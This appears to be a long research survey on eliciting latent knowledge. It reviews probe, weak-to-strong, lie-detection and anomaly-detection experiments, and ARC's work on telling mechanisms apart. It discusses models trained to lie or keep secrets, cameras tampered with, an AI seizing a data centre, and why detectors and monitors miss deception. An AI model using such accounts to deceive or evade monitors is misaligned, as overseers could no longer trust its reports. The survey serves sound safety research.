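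In a subtler experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified. It only showed her sorting earlier texts by topic. She always sorted them correctly unless they were about a company, and she got those wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes did well on other topics and differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

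The true answers here didn't depend on Alice, and the model represented them well enough for a probe trained with labels to find them. A probe that reports what somebody believes, and is right wherever that person is right, looks a lot like a human simulator. But Alice never supplied any labels, so nothing in training rewarded agreement with her. Farquhar and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation for the film reviews, that the probe may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurred twice. This explanation fits the second experiment less well, since Alice gave no opinion there for the probe to match.

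### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name Alice was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt.

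The labels on Bob's questions, unlike those on Alice's, can distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks what the model is about to output. The researchers measured the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing. On Bob's hard questions, the best probing method reached 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's labels reached 0.53, and probes trained with correct labels on Alice's hard questions reached 0.87, so the method recovered about three quarters of the gap between them. Without the jump in difficulty between training and test questions, it recovered 89%.

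This is good evidence that a reporter trained on easy questions can still report the truth when the model's output is false. However, while probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the output. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended.

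Most of the questions were about subjects like arithmetic and geography, and the models could answer harder questions than the labeled ones. But fine-tuning had also taught each model to work out the correct answer to the kind of question the probe was meant for, whereas nobody trains the SmartVault's predictor on the location of the diamond. The bad reporter also differs from the human simulator, because it copies the model's output rather than a person's beliefs.

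### Weak supervisors and strong students

The most direct early measurement of repeated errors comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much larger student on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, and called the result the ceiling. Their main measure was

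(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that only imitates its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language benchmarks. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Students therefore corrected some of the supervisor's errors and repeated others. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if *e* is above zero.

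The way accuracy changed during training is even more suggestive. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. Its answers moved towards the truth at first, and later towards the supervisor's labels. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language benchmarks, but finding that peak requires the true answers. This drift resembles what the counterexample predicts, and it occurred in models that nobody had told to deceive.

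Burns and colleagues also found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This seems to conflict with the inequality between penalties, which suggests that training should favour simulation more as the model grows. However, the inequality assumes that simulating the supervisor is easy. They warn that it may not have been easy here, since a large model has little reason to have learned how small models go wrong. Future models will probably have detailed representations of human behaviour, which would make people easier to imitate. The students had also been trained on a lot of text in which people answer similar questions correctly, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to elicit.

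The researchers greatly improved results on language benchmarks by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer errors. In a few settings, agreement fell below accuracy. The researchers also tried a chain of intermediate models, much like the sequence of reporters in the contest. It helped with chess puzzles, only slightly with language benchmarks, and not at all with people's preferences.

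The ceiling shows that the student had clearly learned more than its supervisor. The true answers were independent of the small model's beliefs but often depended on human beliefs. The preference labels, for instance, record what people chose.

### Character's opinion and suggestible evaluator

Label-free methods have improved since CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that a model can predict from one another. It reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems and a test of common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

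Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such benchmarks are too easy because nothing in them stands out to the model more than the truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt added that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2.

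The methods included CCS, repeated prompting with the model's own labels, and a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. That probe is a small version of the first ELK proposal. In a second test, the researchers used public statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with prompts about accuracy, every method except one group of combined probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels.

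In the mathematics test, the truth didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model also had the relevant knowledge, since the same methods did better on the same problems without the character. But as with Alice, the character didn't label anything, so the result shows that an opinion can displace the truth but doesn't show that training on flawed labels causes this. Canavan and colleagues add that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the true answers to check against.

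An experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* does include a flawed supervisor. A model is given a one-digit addition problem with a proposed answer and must judge whether it is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *u* for accepting it. The value of *u* represents how suggestible the evaluator is and varies between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. If *u* averages 1, a model that always accepts gets the same average reward on wrong answers as one that always tells the truth. This is close to the tie between the two reporters in ELK.

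The proposed method puts a description of the evaluator's suggestibility in each prompt during training. After training, the prompt describes an evaluator who isn't suggestible at all, a case that never occurred in training. Each condition had nine runs with different random seeds.

| Training condition | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
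| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The method worked well in six runs and failed in three, which the average in the last row doesn't show. The original model already had 47.4% false positives and 52.6% accuracy. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model accepted nearly every proposed answer and about half of them were wrong. So the flawed reward mostly preserved an existing tendency to accept answers.

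The correct sum doesn't depend on what an evaluator believes, and a model of this size presumably knows how to add single digits. A suggestible evaluator in effect doesn't check the addition. The method is weak as an answer to ELK because somebody has to describe the evaluator's flaws. People can describe a known tendency to be swayed, but the SmartVault's owner doesn't know which facts about transistors are missing from the labels.

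### Models that lie on cue

Other researchers train models to lie and then try to catch them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. One is a language model that reads the reasoning a model writes before answering. Another uses the probabilities the model assigns to answers to follow-up questions, and the other two are probes on the model's activations. Across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie.

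Detectors are harder to test on models trained to lie. These researchers define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green might still believe it's blue, might have come to believe it's green, or might produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed their false statements to be false.

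They therefore trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One, which believes the user is a woman, uses feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies by the original models, but only 0.50–0.65 on these 13 models, where 0.5 means guessing. The detector that reads the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models that state the belief there. They acknowledge a circularity, since showing that a model is lying already requires a way to detect the lie.

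The true answers in this experiment concern the model's own beliefs and habits, so they don't depend on what people think, and the model has information that its questioner lacks. The model still may not resemble a human simulator, because a model trained to lie on cue has two ways of answering, and a detector can learn the difference between them. The cue is the name Bob in the quirky models and an instruction to deceive in the lie-detection data used in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). In that data, a reply counts as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, gets wrong a statement that it otherwise answers correctly.

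A human simulator's correct answers in training and its false answers later come from the same computation, so there may be no change for a detector to find. The simulator may never even compare its answer with the truth. A detector's success or failure at catching cued liars could therefore be weak evidence of whether it can catch human simulators.

The same is true of models trained to keep a secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. But such a model has to represent the word internally to give good hints, while a human simulator has no comparable need to keep track of the truth.

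Ordinary models might be better subjects. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studies eight models, none trained to deceive, that reliably correct a false claim when asked about it directly but often let it stand when it comes up in a routine task. Measurements on the open-weight models suggest that they register the error in both cases. Still, leaving an error alone is milder than asserting it, and the result doesn't show that the models were predicting what the user believes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also applies honesty training and lie detection to models that were not made to lie for an experiment.

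Any such measurement also depends on how the researchers set up the test. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the same model explored a text adventure on a limited budget. Its rate of strong claims was 15% when the game presented the budget as a lantern associated with death and 38% when it presented the budget as a neutral meter. The paper treats this finding as a hypothesis for further testing, but it is a reason to use more than one setting when measuring how often a model follows its supervisor.

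### What the results mean for the conjectures

Most of these experiments bear on the conjecture about behaviour-only training, the weakest of the four. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem confirms it for one loss. The confidence term also depends only on the student's answers, and it moves the student towards the truth. This is consistent with the conjecture, which concerns what a loss can guarantee. A student equally confident in a human simulator's answers would do just as well on the confidence term, and better on the labels.

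Nobody in these experiments penalized a reporter's length or running time and then increased the size of the predictor, so the conjecture about these penalties remains largely untested. The linear probes do offer a hint. The probe for Alice's opinion corresponds to the human simulator that reuses the predictor's own model of people. It has the same number of weights as the probe for the truth and takes the same time to run, because the language model has already computed what both probes read. Here *R(S)* = *R(T)*, so no penalty on the probe's size could favour the honest one.

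No experiment of this kind can settle whether worst-case ELK is impossible. The evidence is mixed on the conjecture that nobody can efficiently tell the two mechanisms apart. Besides training probes, Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to the normal pattern of activity on Alice's easy questions and used it to flag anything unusual. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, on the same scale where 0.5 means guessing. However, Cooney and colleagues' activation probes did little or no better than chance on some of the models trained to lie. Neither result involves a reporter that simulates people. The detector's score may also partly reflect how visible the cue was, since Bob's name was in every prompt it had to flag.

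## Narrowing the conjecture to one hard case: telling mechanisms apart

A conjecture about every training method is hard to test because each new proposal has its own loss, penalty and data, all of which can be debated at length. It helps to find the smallest problem that still contains the difficulty. If that problem has no solution, we can rule out every method that depends on solving it without examining each proposal separately. A solution would remove much of the support for the conjecture. A small problem is also easier to explain to mathematicians who don't know the SmartVault example.

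In 2022 ARC settled on a problem that involves no reporter, human labels or regularizer. A predictor forecasts footage of a diamond on its pedestal. The footage is normally coherent because the diamond is there and the cameras record it, but after tampering it is coherent because somebody designed it to look that way. The two forecasts may be identical even though different mechanisms produce them. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, written by Christiano, asks whether an efficient procedure can always determine from the predictor's internals which mechanism produced a forecast.

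An honest reporter would be such a procedure, since one could ask it whether the diamond is there. So if no efficient procedure exists, no efficient honest reporter exists either. It is less clear that an efficient procedure would give us an honest reporter, because detecting that a forecast has an unusual cause doesn't answer every question about the diamond. ARC was also unsure whether the difference in mechanism would be enough even to rule out tampering.

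### The Fermat test

Christiano's best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random *a* smaller than *n*, computes the remainder when *aⁿ* is divided by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Repeated squaring makes this fast even for enormous numbers. A prime always passes. Most other numbers fail, and most of those that pass will fail with a second *a*. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

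561 passes for a different reason than a prime does. If a prime *p* does not divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. When *n* is prime, it has no other prime factor, so this fact is enough to explain why it passes. For 561, the fact applies separately to each of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17. By coincidence, 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than those primes, so *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by each of the three that doesn't divide *a*. Multiplying by *a* shows that *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder on division by all three primes, including any that divide *a*, and therefore on division by 561.

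In the analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to footage of a diamond, a prime to a real diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Carmichael numbers are rare, but their rarity offers little protection once someone starts searching. Suppose we want a number above 3 that always passes the test and is divisible by 3. No prime qualifies, so a search that uses the test as its definition of "prime" will return the Carmichael number 561. The search for a plan in the SmartVault could go wrong in the same way if most plans that look good and are easy to carry out involve tampering.

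A finer test does separate the two cases. If *n* is prime and *x*² leaves remainder 1, then *n* divides (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so *x* can only be 1 or −1, up to multiples of *n*. The Rabin-Miller test looks for a square root of 1 that breaks this rule. It starts from *a*ⁿ⁻¹ and keeps halving the exponent for as long as the result is 1. Here are the remainders for *a* = 2, with the prime 569 for comparison:

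| Exponent | Remainder modulo 561 | Remainder modulo 569 |
|---|---|---|
| *n* − 1 | 2⁵⁶⁰ → 1 | 2⁵⁶⁸ → 1 |
| (*n* − 1)/2 | 2²⁸⁰ → 1 | 2²⁸⁴ → 1 |
| (*n* − 1)/4 | 2¹⁴⁰ → 67 | 2¹⁴² → 568, which is −1 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is not prime. We can also use 67 to find the factors of 561, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561. The factor 33 divides 66, and the factor 17 divides 68.

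### A principle with no known exception

Christiano wanted to test the principle that wherever two mechanisms are clearly distinct, some efficient method distinguishes them. Primality fits this principle because of tests like Rabin-Miller. He had no counterexample and asked for one, meaning a function that can output 1 for two clearly different reasons, with no known efficient way to tell which reason applies to a given input.

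Even so, he guessed that there was only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the principle is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The other 80% includes cases where the principle is true but too weak to do so. He was doubtful partly because a statement about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and most statements that sweeping are false. Exceptions are also hard to look for because nobody has stated the principle precisely. Without a definition of "distinct mechanisms", a defender could always reply that the two mechanisms in a proposed exception weren't distinct.

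An intuitive argument on the other side is that it would be strange for hidden structure to affect what a circuit does and yet leave no detectable trace. Christiano thought mathematics undermined this somewhat. A primality test can show that a number has factors without finding them. A determinant, a single number computed from a table, can show that everybody in a group can be paired with a suitable job without showing who gets which. In both cases, structure affects the result while staying implicit, but it is still detectable, so these examples weaken the intuition without refuting the principle.

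The Fermat test showed what a hard case would look like but was not itself a hard case, so it fell just short of being evidence for an obstruction.

### Having a distinguisher and finding it

The example is more worrying because the finer test can be hard to find. People knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first had a fast test without its blind spot. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor that works like the Fermat test and never find the counterpart of Rabin-Miller. An efficient distinguisher would then exist, but the developers wouldn't have it.

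Christiano wanted an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the stronger test. One hope was to describe the stronger test as a small modification of the Fermat test, for instance by pointing at certain parts of it and adding the instruction "randomize these." If the modification takes fewer parameters to describe than the Fermat test, finding the modification might be no harder than finding the Fermat test.

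He thought the most promising target was a randomized version of another primality test, AKS. It replaces the number *a* with the expression *a* + *X*, where *X* is an unspecified variable, and checks whether

(*a* + *X*)ⁿ = *a* + *X*ⁿ modulo *n*.

If *n* is prime, all the middle terms of the expansion vanish, but if *n* is 561 and *a* is 1, the *X*³ term survives with coefficient 187. The full expansion takes far too long to write out for a large *n*, so the test shortens it by setting *X*ʳ = 1 for some small *r*. The change from *a* to *a* + *X* looks tiny, but nobody had a general procedure that would suggest it, and finding it that way would seem to mean discovering something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers. Christiano called that "a tall order". He also noted that a short description wouldn't settle the matter, because gradient descent might still find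 one test more easily than the other.

This split the conjectured obstruction into two claims. The first, that no efficient distinguisher exists, had no example to support it. The second, that training may fail to find one, was much more plausible, and the primality example supported it.

### If the principle is false

A predictor that resembled the Fermat test would in some sense not know whether the diamond was safe, so its wrong answers might not count as failures of ELK. Christiano didn't want to dismiss the case on those grounds, because "knowledge" was still so vague that people could use it to define away any failure they didn't understand. An AI that took control by tampering with cameras would also be just as dangerous if it didn't know it was tampering.

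The problem would also extend well beyond ELK. A loss that rewards honest answers is useless if gradient descent can't train a model to give them. Interpretability, the attempt to understand a network by studying its parts, could replace a missing loss function but not a distinguisher that doesn't exist. Debate and amplification would face the same opaque predictors, although they might become uncompetitive rather than unsafe. Christiano therefore looked for other features of tampering that a method could use, and set out three approaches.

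The most practical approach is to make tampering harder than doing the job properly, with many redundant sensors and AI systems that look for weaknesses in them. The overseers would only have to judge whether a particular record might be the result of tampering, rather than detect every theft, and they could reject anything odd. Christiano worried that if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a data centre's files, whoever seizes the data centre can rewrite the evidence. He also found it frightening to rely on a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could, held back only by the defenders' physical advantage.

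A less demanding version makes the sensors just strong enough that nobody can fool them by accident. Tampering would then succeed only if the planner aimed at it, and that aim might be detectable inside the planner even when the predictor shows nothing. This could fail because a planner might also find plans that work without distinguishing why they work. Still, Christiano noticed that the primality example doesn't carry over easily to planners, which suggests that this may be a different problem.

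The last approach, which Christiano described as a vague catch-all, starts from how strange the situation is. "Is prime" is close to a brute fact about a number, whereas a diamond in a room has parts, a location and a history, and a good predictor probably has some working model of these. If researchers could define that kind of understanding and show that it excludes cases like the Fermat test, they could check whether a real system has it.

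### Detecting an unusual reason

ARC's main plan still assumed that the principle was true. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the plan with the same vault. Researchers collect many cases in which they are confident that nobody tampered, and find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in them. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new forecast, and if it doesn't, they treat that forecast as suspect. They don't need to know what the tampering looks like or translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

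They do need a definition of an explanation. Requiring a proof would be too demanding for a large neural network. In an interview by Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu discussed a substitute, the heuristic arguments that mathematicians use when they can't prove something. For example, one such argument suggests that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A number near *x* has about a 1 / ln *x* chance of being prime. If we presume that *n* and *n* + 2 are prime independently of each other, there should be infinitely many such pairs. This isn't a proof, and a hidden connection between the two numbers could overturn it, but most mathematicians find such arguments convincing. ARC hoped that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would let them define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

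Experiments have so far tested a simpler version of the plan. Mallen and colleagues built a detector for the models that err when they see Bob's name, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports many other detectors that compare a model's internal features on new inputs with those on trusted ones. Some separated the two very well on some tasks, but none did so across all the models and tasks. These detectors look for unusual activity without first constructing an explanation, so their failures are little evidence about whether ARC's full proposal would work. The failures do show that unusual activity inside the network is not a reliable sign that a different mechanism produced the output.

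The original question was still open at this point, but it now had a prerequisite. One has to know that the predictor's behaviour has an explanation before asking whether two explanations differ.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always happens for a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) turns a restricted version of this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

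The first version was about circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed because many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output whatever the input, so always getting 1 isn't surprising. A checker could also just try a few random inputs, without any explanation. A second version was about circuits with 2*n* input bits and *n* output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helped, because an all-zero output can be too rare to find. But random circuits still didn't behave like random functions, so Neyman switched to reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone and different inputs always give different outputs.

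Let *C* be a reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Let *P(C)* be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture says that there is a checking algorithm *V*, running in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size), which takes *C* and a string of advice *π* and meets two conditions:

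1. For every *C* with property *P*, there is a *π* of length polynomial in the size of *C* such that *V(C, π)* = 1.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no such *π* exists.

Some arithmetic shows why *P* would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and if *C* behaves like a random shuffle, each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is roughly

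(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, we would expect 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property, and the advice can include this fact.

Advice can fall short of a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. When *n* = 10, only 1,024 cases matter, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating the property, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of having it. Advice that points out the untouched bits therefore raises the probability enormously. The checker has to accept all such circuits, including some that lack the property, because it can't distinguish those from the ones that have it.

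That tolerance for error makes the conjecture believable. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about short proofs that most complexity theorists think is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, so it may be less likely to be true than it seems.

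Some coincidences don't need an explanation. Jacob Hilton of ARC explained that if a claim takes 10 bits to specify and should hold 1% of the time, we should expect about 10 such claims to be true by chance. The principle concerns coincidences that happen much more often than their descriptions would suggest. Hilton also wrote that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if *P* turned out to be unsurprising in a random circuit.

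Neyman reported that in experiments with small circuits, the structure that gave a circuit the property was obvious on inspection. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a small circuit has little room for hidden structure. He suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance, so a checker that seems to work might be the best anyone can get.

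The conjecture is far more precise than the 2022 principle, but it is about whether one surprising behaviour has a short explanation, while the principle was about how to tell two behaviours apart. Even if the conjecture is true, that wouldn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanation or use it to detect tampering. Neyman wrote that if it is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

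### Criticism from inside ARC

David Matolcsi (2025) described in detail what could go wrong with this plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of the plan, though ARC supported him in writing the criticism. He found the no-coincidence principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible for mathematics. His main objections concern networks trained on data about the world.

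When a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became famous, so an explanation of the model's behavior has to take that fact as given. But an explanation that also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to explains nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given. ARC hoped to avoid that decision by scoring explanations and giving the search for them a fixed budget, so that the important parts would come first.

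Matolcsi thought this only moved the problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately. If the scoring rewards such explanations, the search may use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics and never get to the part of the network that plans a deception. The search has to explain what the model has learned and little more, and Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define that limit.

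Another objection is that we often explain events by someone's goals, as when we expect food in a shop because competent people are paid to put it there. We could explain the vault footage the same way, by saying that the camera shows a diamond because a capable AI wants it to. This explanation holds whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera, so it doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms.

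Anomaly detection can fail in the opposite way, by flagging too many differences. Suppose the vault floods, which never happened in training, and the AI saves the diamond by raising the pedestal. The diamond is still there, but it is unclear whether it is there for the usual reason. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi listed false alarms of this kind among the objections that worried him most.

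This makes the positive programme look harder, but it doesn't prove that mechanisms are indistinguishable. It also shows that the lack of a definition of a distinct mechanism caused practical problems as well as philosophical ones. Matolcsi wrote that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, and that his own estimate was much lower.

### Matching sampling

Meanwhile, ARC had been looking for a measurable goal. Neyman's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how ARC turned to trying to beat random sampling as a way of understanding what a network outputs, and introduces the matching sampling principle. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC gives the average-case form of the principle, which is that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling over random instances of that architecture.

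"Mechanistic" has no exact definition here, but the working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't examined resembles behaviour you have. ARC's example is a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even count of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want its average over the first 2³⁰ numbers. We check 1,000 of them at random and find 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, which sum to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the values are balanced and unrelated to one another. The unchecked values are therefore still presumed to average zero, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, about 0.00000004.

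If the presumption is wrong, the estimate could be terrible. ARC claims that there would then be a reason the presumption failed, which one could give to the estimator as advice. The rule matters for safety because sampling extrapolates from the inputs developers try, and a model may behave well on all of those but badly on another.

This has already worked for some networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks of stacked layers. The method starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as their mean and variance, uses the weights to work out the next layer's statistics, and continues to the output. For wide networks with random weights, it was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. The paper conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure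 if it is also given the history of how the parameters were selected, and calls this conjecture bold. If it is true, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

ARC has also opened a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for random networks. Anyone can measure an estimate's error, so entries no longer depend, as they did in 2022, on whether a breaker can think of a plausible story of how they could fail. But random networks contain no tampering and little other structure. The hard part is extending the method to trained networks, whose weights are highly structured.

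For trained networks, ARC wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as advice. The reason is that examining the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a finished network could be like that, examining its weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's plan therefore accepts a limited version of the old obstruction, in which distinguishing mechanisms may well be infeasible from the finished network alone, but a method that also uses information from training might still succeed.

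The new approach also changed ARC's answer to Matolcsi. In a 2026 reply below his essay, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that facts about pure computation would no longer count as brute facts. A method should be able to work out how much losing the queen hurts a chess program's chances. Only facts about the outside world, such as which surname follows "Barack", have to come from data. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters, learned during training, that helps answer typical questions about the network. Nobody would have to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the answer. Under this answer, ARC can't dismiss a failure on a purely computational problem as a fact about the world.

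Mechanistic anomaly detection, meanwhile, has become optional. According to the 2026 account, nobody has stated the hope behind it as a well-defined conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside for now. So ARC has neither confirmed nor refuted the obstruction it isolated in 2022. It first wants to know whether one can explain a trained network well enough to predict what it will do.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, back as executive director, splits that question in two. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, the gap that the Fermat test exposed, at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6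 to 12 months.

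## Proving a conjectured obstruction

After stating an obstruction precisely, researchers can try to prove it or find a method that refutes it. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, recommended alternating between the two. She had collected over 100 proofs that a group of communicating computers can't do some task, or can't do it without a certain amount of resources. She found that her intuitions about which way a result would go were wrong about half the time, so she and her colleagues would work on an algorithm until they got stuck, then on an impossibility proof until they got stuck, and then return to the algorithm.

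A failed algorithm can suggest an impossibility proof, since the reason it fails may apply to all algorithms, and a failed proof may show what a working algorithm needs. In one case, *n* programs shared a single variable and took turns using a resource. Lynch's group had proved, under a technical assumption, that the variable needs at least *n*/2 possible values if no program is to wait forever. They expected to raise this bound to *n*, because fair turns seemed to require enough values for every program to record its presence. Their attempts at a proof kept failing, and the reasons suggested what a correct algorithm would have to look like. The resulting algorithm had no practical use, but it needed only about *n*/2 values, which refuted the conjectured bound of *n*.

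The simplest proof in the survey, by Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard, has two programs, P and Q, that share a variable with two values. Only one program may use a resource at a time, and each must eventually get its turn. With so few values, there must be two situations that look identical to P but require different actions. For example, Q may be using the resource in one, so P must wait, while in the other Q doesn't need it, so P must go ahead. Since P does the same thing in both, it is wrong in one.

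Lynch found that all the proofs rest on the idea that a program with the same information in two situations behaves the same way in both. The argument against behaviour-only training has a similar structure, but with two reporters that get the same loss instead of two situations that look the same.

Lynch also warned that a badly stated problem can make the result trivial. If a program must always get the resource eventually, but its current user never has to give it back, the task is trivially impossible. A statement that demands too little has trivial solutions. ELK can be misstated in either way. No reporter can reveal a fact that the predictor never worked out, so a statement that required this would be impossible to satisfy. If "I don't know" always counted as honest, a reporter could satisfy the statement by giving that answer to every question.

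### A recipe for counterexamples

One way to prove that every proposal fails is to find a procedure that turns any proposal into its own counterexample. Philosophy has a good example. In 1963 Edmund Gettier attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, using cases in which a justified belief is true only by luck. Other philosophers added conditions to the definition, and critics found new cases. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that this would never end, because critics can always do the following:

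1. Take a belief that meets the proposed condition well enough for knowledge, but is false through bad luck.
2. Change some unrelated fact so that the belief is true after all, and leave the person's evidence and reasoning as they were.

Suppose Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair, fifteen feet away in dim light. Her eyesight is normally good enough for this, so she justifiably believes that her husband is in the living room. But the man is her husband's brother, who she has good reason to think is in Australia. Now suppose her husband is on the other side of the room, where she can't see him. Her belief is true and no less justified than before, but she doesn't know that he is there.

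The recipe assumes that justification is closely connected to truth but doesn't guarantee it. If justification guaranteed truth, no belief could satisfy step 1. Zagzebski considers a stricter definition, which requires that no further evidence exists that would undermine the belief. In its strongest form, this condition excludes all false beliefs, since there is always some evidence against a false belief. The word "true" in the definition is then redundant.

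The recipe works again if the condition is weakened. A doctor concludes from a patient's symptoms and blood test that he has virus X. Nothing she could reasonably find out counts against this, but an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies in his blood are left over from an old infection. If the patient has also caught virus X again, but too recently for it to have had any effect, the doctor is right only by luck.

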